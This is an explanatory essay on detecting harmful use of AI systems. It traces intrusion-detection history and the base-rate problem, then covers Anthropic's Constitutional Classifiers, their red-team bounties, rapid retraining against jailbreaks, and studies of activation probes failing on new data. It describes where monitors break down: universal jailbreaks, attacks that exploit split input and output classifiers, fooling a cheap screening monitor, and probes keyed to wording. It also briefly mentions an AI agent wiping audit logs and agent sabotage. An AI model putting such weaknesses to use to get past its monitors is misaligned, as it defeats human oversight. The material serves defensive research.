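Dorothy Denning described a general design for a computer anomaly detector in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone exploiting a weakness in a system would have to use the system abnormally, so a monitor could detect intruders without information about which weakness they had exploited. The monitor keeps statistical profiles of each user's activity, such as how often they log in, how much processor time they use and how many files they open. It compares each new log entry with the matching profile, reports anything abnormal and updates the profile.

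One of Denning's tests flags a value x that is more than d standard deviations from the user's average:

|x − μ| > dσ.

This is the Mahalanobis distance for a single feature. Suppose an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and d is 4. The monitor raises an alarm if she opens more than 80. If her daily counts follow a bell curve, this will happen by chance on fewer than one day in 10,000. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, we can guarantee only that it will happen on at most one day in 16, by Chebyshev's inequality. Office work has busy days at the end of each quarter, so the true rate could be far from the bell curve estimate.

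Denning left open whether a monitor could tell anomalies caused by intruders from anomalies with other causes.

The alternative, misuse detection, starts from known attacks. An expert writes a description of each one, called a signature, and the monitor flags whatever matches. Stefan Axelsson compared the two approaches in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signatures catch known attacks quickly but have difficulty with unknown ones, and someone must keep updating them. Anomaly detection might catch new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into a rule.

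As in the office example, a signature describes the characteristics of harm and covers less than a harm classifier does. Axelsson notes, though, that the writer of a signature can make it more general, so that it catches more variations of the attack but also raises more false alarms.

Early systems also mixed the approaches. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a monitor for the computer network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The monitor summarised each user's activity in a weekly profile, then checked the profile against rules that experts had written to judge whether the activity was wrong.

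### The base-rate problem

Axelsson's main argument is that intrusions are so rare that even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would make 20 of those records intrusive. If a monitor caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one benign record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

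The same calculation applies to an AI service. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90%. The monitor then raises 90 true alarms a day, and the number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
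| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If each alarm took five minutes to review, the first row would require about 105 people working eight hours a day, and the second about 11. The monitor in the first row would still look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, because 99% of its alarms there would be real.

The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds that a conversation is harmful × (recall / false positive rate).

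Here the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The monitor in the first row multiplies them by 90, which gives 90 to 9,999. The formula doesn't depend on how the monitor computes its score, so it applies to both anomaly detectors and harm classifiers. It also shows why the false positive rate matters more than recall for a monitor that is already fairly good. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would improve the odds by a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would improve them tenfold.

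Raising the threshold achieves this only by sharply reducing recall. In the earlier example with two clusters, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% lowers the classifier's recall on known harm from 75% to 24% and the detector's from 55% to 12%. The share of the new cluster that the detector flags also falls, from 87% to 43%. To reach the bottom row of the table without losing this much recall, developers need a better monitor.

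All these figures depend on the assumed base rate. If 1% of conversations were harmful, nearly half the alarms would be real even at a false positive rate of 1%. Axelsson acknowledged that he had to guess his base rate too. False alarms may be a minor problem for a developer screening for rude messages, but a developer looking for rare sabotage by an AI agent could get a higher proportion of them than the table shows.

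Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most about half the alarms being false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting the device well before half its alarms were false. Security teams now call this problem alert fatigue, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) is a survey of it.

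When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, the anomaly detectors missed it by at least a factor of ten. The best signature-based system in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close. But the comparison favours signatures less than it seems to. Detection rates in that test fell sharply on attacks the systems had not seen before. False alarms did not rise to match, and Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. He couldn't check because he couldn't get the data under US export restrictions. His evidence on anomaly detection was also limited to one study of two fairly simple statistical detectors.

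Some of the better results came from another study he reviewed, in which the monitors had a narrower task. They learned the short sequences of requests that nine Unix programs normally make to the operating system. Two of the methods came close to meeting his requirement. A single program does far fewer things than a person at a keyboard, so its normal behaviour is easier to describe.

### Why anomaly detectors were studied more than used

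In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but almost all the monitors in actual use were misuse detectors. They thought machine learning was better at finding things similar to what it had already seen than at finding something new. They also gave several reasons why machine learning was especially hard to apply to intrusion detection, and these carry over to AI systems to different degrees.

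The mix of programs, the length of connections and the amount of data in normal network traffic can all change greatly within a short time, even on one network. A detector therefore either raises constant alarms or has to accept almost anything as normal. A general-purpose chatbot has this problem at least as badly, since its users may ask for a sonnet, help with a tax return or a summary of a court case. Its developers also sometimes replace the underlying model, which can suddenly change what normal replies and activations look like. The analogy is weaker for an AI agent with one job, whose normal behaviour may be closer to that of a single Unix program. Developers of AI monitors also have pretrained language models, which already capture much of how ordinary text varies, whereas a network detector in 2010 had to learn what was normal from a sample of local traffic.

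Mistakes also do more harm in security than in most uses of machine learning. Sommer and Paxson contrasted intrusion detection with product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm. A false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. The same is true of AI services when a person reviews the alarms. If the service blocks flagged replies automatically, a false alarm stops a user from getting a reply to a harmless request. But an AI developer can send flagged conversations to a second, more expensive monitor, which is still cheaper than having a person review them all. Suppose the second monitor also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 90 true and 9,999 false alarms in the first row of the table, it would pass on 81 true and 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes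 the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a harmless question about pesticides that sets off one is likely to set off the other, so the gain would be smaller.

Of Sommer and Paxson's reasons, the most important for AI monitors is the gap between "unusual" and "malicious", which they called a semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags unusual traffic, but the security team needs to know whether it is an attack, and that can depend on what the organisation allows. Microsoft gives the example of a user who signs in from a new and uncommon location. This is routine in a company that relies on suppliers around the world, but it may indicate an attack in a tightly controlled one.

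The gap between unusual and harmful behaviour is at least as wide for AI outputs. The office agent that tabulated the canteen menu was just as unusual as the one that wiped the audit logs. But AI outputs are easier to investigate. A reviewer or another language model can read a conversation and judge whether it is harmful, while a recording of network traffic takes an expert to interpret. Adding such a judge closes some of the gap, but it also adds a second monitor with its own criteria for harm. If those criteria come from known cases, the judge may dismiss the new kinds of harm that the anomaly detector was meant to find.

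Attackers can also disguise malicious activity by imitating normal behaviour. In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) treated legitimate use and misuse as two random processes and proved that the difference between their probability densities limits any detector's accuracy. If the two processes produced the same logs equally often, no detector of either design could do better than chance on those logs.

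The last reason is that researchers lack good data for evaluation. Organisations rarely share their network traffic because it contains private information, and in 2010 researchers still relied on simulated traffic from the DARPA tests of the late 1990s. Private conversations with chatbots are just as hard to share. A company that runs an AI service can test a monitor on its own traffic, but outside researchers mostly can't. Even the company may have few confirmed examples of the harms it fears most.

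AI researchers can write new test conversations with a language model, run them through the system they want to protect and repeat the experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a working company network. But their tests will have the weakness Axelsson suspected in the DARPA test if they invent new harms each time and always draw the harmless conversations from the same source.

### How security products combine the two

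Researchers proposed combining misuse and anomaly detection as early as 1988, and commercial products now do so, but they don't give the two kinds of signal equal weight. One example is Microsoft Sentinel, which collects logs from across an organisation and searches them for threats. According to Microsoft's current documentation, most of Sentinel's detection rules are queries written by experts, which raise an alert when they find enough matches. Another rule compares logs with lists of internet addresses already linked to attacks. Sentinel's anomaly rules learn a baseline and flag departures from it, but they don't raise alerts. They write each anomaly to a table, which analysts can search when they investigate something else.

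The baselines closely resemble Denning's profiles. Microsoft describes one set that compares each user with their own history, their peers and the whole organisation. A second set usually trains for 7 to 21 days on a particular type of event, such as downloads. Each anomaly gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from the baseline. Microsoft calls activity outside the baseline "anomalous and therefore suspicious", but also says that anomalies don't necessarily indicate "malicious or even suspicious behavior". On 8 March 2026 it withdrew two of the detections, both for domain names generated by malware, because their results were poor.

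Microsoft regards a single anomaly as a weak sign of an attack, but a combination of anomalies at different stages of a possible attack as a clear one. By the base-rate formula, each signal multiplies the odds of an attack by its recall divided by its false positive rate, provided the signals are independent of each other among both harmful and benign cases. A few weak signals together can therefore make an attack likely even when the base rate is too low for any one of them to do so.

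Amazon's cloud business sells a similar service, GuardDuty, which uses machine learning to connect signals from network traffic, running programs, commands sent to the cloud system and malware over an extended period. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) announced two new types of alert, each reporting a sequence of events as one attack on a group of machines. These descriptions come from the vendors, so they are better evidence of how the products work than of how effective they are.

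An AI developer could use an anomaly detector in the same way, to choose which conversations to examine more closely or to raise the priority of an alarm from a harm classifier. This would keep false alarms down. But if an unforeseen harm set off only the anomaly detector, the record would stay in a table until somebody had a reason to search for it.

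## Constitutional Classifiers: a trained boundary under attack

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses harm classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sentinel's anomaly rules only record anomalies in a table, but the classifiers block the reply when they detect harm. Anthropic has also offered hundreds of people money to get past them, so there is unusually good evidence on how well a trained boundary works against people looking for gaps in it.

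*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which was mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. A method that works on only a few questions is much less dangerous, because making a weapon takes many steps and an untrained person can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

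### From a written list to a classifier

The developers begin with what they call a constitution, which consists of a list of forbidden content and a list of permitted content, both in ordinary English. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, cleaning products and the chemistry of cooking.

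A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers discard accidental refusals and use software to vary the rest, for example by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding features of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. They fine-tune two language models on this material to serve as an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads Claude's reply. Either classifier can block the exchange.

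This avoids the shortage of data that held back intrusion detection, because it doesn't require records of real people trying to build weapons. But the harmful examples can only cover the kinds of harm on the forbidden list.

The permitted list includes harmless chemistry, other harmless activities, and harmful activities that don't involve chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting. Some of the other harmless activities, such as "purification of natural gas", share words with the forbidden list. These examples serve as near misses, because each rules out an easy but wrong boundary. If a classifier's only benign examples were small talk, it could score well in training by flagging everything about chemistry, or everything that sounded criminal.

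Sharma and colleagues checked this by training classifiers without the permitted list but with the contractors' conversations. Including the list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harm because they teach it to give low scores to requests such as school chemistry. If those requests get high scores, the developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more harmful requests then pass. Leaving out any one of the three kinds of permitted content also made the classifiers worse, so examples far from chemistry helped too.

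Near misses help only if they are labelled correctly. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent attacks for training, but some of its supposedly benign examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the boundary. The later classifiers were not trained on this material, but they still made many mistakes near the boundary. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

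### Scoring an answer as it appears

Claude's users see each answer as the model generates it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. In training, the classifier minimises

λ × (loss on predicting the text) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate after token t. The binary cross-entropy, BCE, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text, which makes it less likely to overfit.

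Once the system has stopped an answer, a low score on a later token can't undo the decision. The highest estimate so far therefore matters more than the latest. If qₜ is the classifier's raw estimate at token t, Sharma and colleagues set

pₜ = (1 − ω)qₜ + ω max(q₁, …, qₜ)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token contributes to learning, which keeps training stable. Later, a harmless answer that briefly scores 0.9 goes on being penalised at every token that follows, much as a user would lose the rest of the answer.

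Stopping an answer is useful only if it happens before the answer contains harmful information. In a test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model graded the cut answers and found harmful information in only 117 of them.

### What the attackers achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all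 their reports.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used it. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, with a longer permitted list, and tested them on software-generated attacks. Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page named after the paper.

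| | Bug bounty | Automated test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | about 183 people | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 people |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | none by hand | 3,700 hours |
| Result | no universal jailbreak | success fell from 86% to 4.4% | one universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | no figure given |
| Added compute | no figure given | 23.7% | no figure given |

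The estimates of hours are rough. For the bounty, the 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The increase in refusals was 19 conversations, or 0.38% of a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. The classifiers had a larger effect on a set of user questions about chemistry, where Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

The automated test included 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data, so the classifiers did more than memorise known attacks. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas people can learn from being blocked, drop methods that fail and refine those that work. The average success rate over many methods is therefore a poor guide to how often the best one succeeds. Attackers can also repeat a method. If it succeeded 4.4% of the time and its attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give about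 a 90% chance of at least one success.

In the demonstration, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched a live service. But a determined attacker might work for longer than a week.

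### Reusing the model's own computation

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that need less compute by reusing what the guarded model already computes. They trained probes on its activations and, separately, retrained only its last layer as a harm classifier. Both kinds of monitor took only the prompt as input and were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information on biological weapons.

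A simple probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. This works badly on long prompts, since ten dangerous tokens in a thousand make up only 1% of the average. A better version scores each token and keeps a running average,

EMAₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5EMAₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t. The prompt's score is the highest value that this average reaches. If ten tokens in a row score 0.9, it reaches almost 0.9 however long the rest of the prompt is.

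Because AUROC is unreliable at low false positive rates, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared monitors by their average recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced so that the low rates counted as much as the high ones. The model with one retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that would increase compute by 25%. The running-average probe did at least as well as a separate classifier that would increase it by 2%. The researchers estimated that the retrained layer would increase compute by about 4% and the probe by about 0.1%, but these figures are illustrative because the model's real architecture is confidential.

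The retrained layer also fitted its training data much less well than fully trained classifiers with equal test performance. Fit to the training data was therefore a poor guide to test performance, and other researchers have seen probes with excellent test scores fail on new data.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also cautioned that the 2,500 prompts from human attackers in their test came from people who had been attacking different classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. Someone who attacked a probe directly might find it easier to beat, partly because it sits inside the model that the attacker is already trying to manipulate. Using a monitor that needs little compute to decide which prompts a stronger one sees adds another risk, because an attacker then only has to fool the first monitor.

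### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system of this kind against people trying to break it. They had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two original classifiers, because a reply may look harmless when read without its prompt. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they used a less compute-intensive classifier to select which exchanges to send to it.

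In the final version, a probe does this screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores before converting them to probabilities, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. In a test on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, combining a probe with a language-model classifier worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, probably because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's.

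The probe also had to learn from labels that apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same polite chemistry question. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving token t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

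where zₜ is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens, and τ was set to 1. In an exchange with only two scores, −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, even if the exchange later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the probe learns to avoid it.

The next table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Compute is relative to the original design.

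| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Compute | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model it guards. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points measured for a different model in 2025. Compared with the original design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

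The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on one discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for the system in the third row, that chance would have been almost 50%. These figures assume that discoveries are independent, but one person may make thousands of related attempts. The guarded models, the prizes and some of the questions also changed between tests.

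No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts working outside the bounty found some for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a bounty's participants find no attack, this shows that an attack is hard for them to find in the time they are willing to spend.

### Retraining on a new attack

When an attack gets through, the developers of a harm classifier can add it to the training data. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how many examples this defence needs. They gave the defenders one successful example from each of six families of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defenders retrained a guard model on these and ordinary harmless prompts.

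The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks from the same families, and more than 15-fold for altered versions of the attacks, which the defenders had not seen. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known attacks, much like the signatures in intrusion detection. These patterns worked well on the original attack families but lost more of their effect on the altered versions, so the retrained classifier again generalised better.

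Retraining is therefore a good response to attacks that somebody has noticed. In the experiment, a separate language model identified the successful attacks by judging the replies afterwards. A real developer would need a similar way to detect attacks, or outsiders who report what they find, and would have to act before attackers did much damage. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid retraining may not be enough if a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

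Companies have since built parts of this process into their services. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes how Anthropic brought back its Fable model with stronger protections after a jailbreak led to a government ban. Anthropic now pays people to report further jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities.

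### Harms outside the list

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the new attacks were new ways of asking for harms that were already in a known collection. Similarly, attackers testing Constitutional Classifiers could invent any method, but the questions they had to get answered all concerned weapons that the constitution covered. A recall of 95% on such attacks is impressive, but it does not show how well the classifiers would detect a harm that nobody had listed.

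The list of permitted topics suggests that the classifiers might do badly on unforeseen harms. Sharma and colleagues wanted to monitor only for chemical weapons, so they trained the classifiers to treat requests about ransomware, espionage and assassination as permitted. Claude's own safety training still applied to those requests. In the earlier example with two clusters, the classifier passed the new cluster because it had no training data there. Here, the developers deliberately labelled many other harms as benign, so an unforeseen harm that resembled them could get a confidently benign score.

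The list may also need to change when the guarded model improves. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, a news report from September 2026, Anthropic designed its safeguards on 2025 models mostly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. It could no longer be sure that newer models were too weak to help experts with dangerous research, so it restricted a wide range of biology that has both peaceful and military uses. A classifier that enforced the 2025 boundary perfectly would have let much of this research through.

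Anthropic has to set different computer security restrictions for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage hacking tasks five times each. Under the restrictions for ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the restrictions for approved professional attackers, who test systems with their owners' permission, the safeguards blocked none, and Claude completed 34. The same request can be harmful from one person and legitimate from another, so neither a harm classifier nor an anomaly detector can determine whether it is harmful from the text alone.

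## Probes for malicious prompts: high test scores and failure on new data

Anthropic trained its probes on large collections of synthetic prompts and paid people to attack the finished system. Researchers elsewhere usually train probes on public collections of malicious and benign prompts, then test them on other prompts from the same collections. The probes often classify more than 98% of these correctly. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested probes on collections not used in training, and many of the results were much worse.

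### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, with two activations x = (1.5, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

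To train the probe, developers run labelled prompts through the language model, save the activations and look for the w and b that minimise the total binary cross-entropy, the loss that Anthropic used for its output classifier. This leaves the language model unchanged. At each training step, prompt i changes w in proportion to (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one, and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives that the prompt is malicious. A malicious prompt that scores 0.3 therefore adds a multiple of 0.7xᵢ to w, and one that scores 0.99 adds the same multiple of 0.01xᵢ.

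A prompt has many tokens, and the probe must give it a single score. Some developers use only the last token's activations, which can carry information from everything before it. Others average over all the tokens.

Probes need very little compute because the guarded model already calculates the activations they use. Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and a guard model of the same size would add about as many again. A linear probe adds 4,096, or about two million times fewer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its probe needed about a millionth of the compute of monitors built from language models.

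### Near-perfect accuracy, then collapse

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion weights. They took at most 500 prompts from each of seven collections of malicious prompts and several collections of benign ones. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Its input was the last token's activations in the last layer.

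For the test on familiar data, the researchers mixed one malicious collection with one benign collection and kept back a fifth of the prompts to test on. For the test on new data, they trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of benign instructions, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are both malicious. They then tested it on Dolly, which is benign, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are malicious. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy after training on BeaverTailsEval, then the accuracy after training on ForbiddenQuestions.

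| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6%, 98.8% | 84.6%, 90.6% | 29.5%, 7.5% | 34.2%, 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100%, 99.4% | 79.2%, 89.8% | 16.5%, 0.0% | 21.7%, 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5%, 99.4% | 86.0%, 94.2% | 29.0%, 7.5% | 41.7%, 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 85.6%, 94.6% | 13.0%, 0.5% | 16.7%, 0.4% |
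| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2%, 99.4% | 81.4%, 95.2% | 10.5%, 0.5% | 12.1%, 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 84.0%, 89.0% | 30.5%, 2.0% | 43.4%, 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 87.6%, 94.8% | 21.0%, 2.5% | 36.2%, 6.9% |

Wang and colleagues describe the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell much more on malicious prompts than on benign ones. It fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, the benign set, and by 56 to 99 points on the two malicious collections, where accuracy is the same as recall. Probes on larger models did no better than probes on smaller ones.

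In nine of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so it did worse than a monitor that flags prompts at random. A badly placed threshold would not produce that result if the probe still ranked malicious prompts above benign ones. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and not AUROC, though, so the ranking can't be fully assessed from their figures.

### What the probes had learned

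Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how malicious prompts are worded, and ran several experiments to check.

They began with naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short sequences of words. On familiar data, these scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Word counts are nearly enough to pass this test, so a high score is no evidence that a classifier detects harm. These scores don't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

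In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original malicious prompts flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions without changing what they asked for. After the rewording, the probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Since the prompts were harmless both before and after, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

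Particular words also affected the probes' results. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also tried probes that read the first or middle layer instead of the last, and probes that used logistic regression or a small neural network as the classifier. These probes still failed on new data. Probes on models that had not been trained to follow instructions failed in much the same way.

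Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. These models could recognise harm in prompts that the probes missed, so the probes failed because of what they had learned to detect.

The cleaned prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, like the prompts that came from Anthropic's list of permitted topics. Alpaca contains mostly everyday instructions, so in training the probes rarely had to distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one phrased the same way. Wang and colleagues used the cleaned prompts only for testing, so their experiments don't show how much training on them would have helped.

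### Holding out whole data sets

Two training collections are very few. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18, with about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Fomin merged two closely related collections, which left 17 for the main test.

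The usual way to test a classifier is cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all the prompts together, train on four-fifths of them, test on the rest and repeat until every prompt has been tested. Fomin compared this with leaving out each of the 17 collections of prompts in turn, training a probe on the other 16 and testing it on the one left out.

Cross-validation gave an AUROC above 0.99 for all four models he compared. When he left out whole collections, it fell to 0.92 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5 2B. The next table shows accuracy on Llama for the six collections with an official test set. The two columns use somewhat different samples of each collection.

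| Collection | Official test set, with the collection in training | Whole collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
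| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

A probe can do well in cross-validation by recognising where a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so identifying the collection is enough to label their prompts correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source collection from the same kind of activations, and it was right 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five collections that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

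To find features that depended on one collection, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. If wⱼ is the weight a probe gives to feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without collection i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one collection is missing has a retention of 3%. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%, which was true of 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. Raising the cutoff from 30% to 70% increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%. Removing the shortcuts on Llama barely changed the results because other features took over their role, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

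He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight or training against a second network that predicted the source. They changed average accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The 1.75-point loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that some of the information about the source is also information about harm.

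The averages hide large differences between datasets and between models. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. It caught 99% of one collection of injections aimed at agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. At a false positive rate of 3%, LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model for conversations, caught 97% of direct harmful requests, while the Llama probe caught 64%. The probe did better on hidden injections, catching 60% compared with LlamaGuard's 27%.

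### Removing the giveaway words

McKenzie and colleagues took more care over the training data. They trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. This category is broader than malicious prompts. They first asked GPT-4o to write examples, but a few words were enough to identify the label. They then had it invent situations and write requests for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded ambiguous cases and examples that a classifier based on word counts could label too easily.

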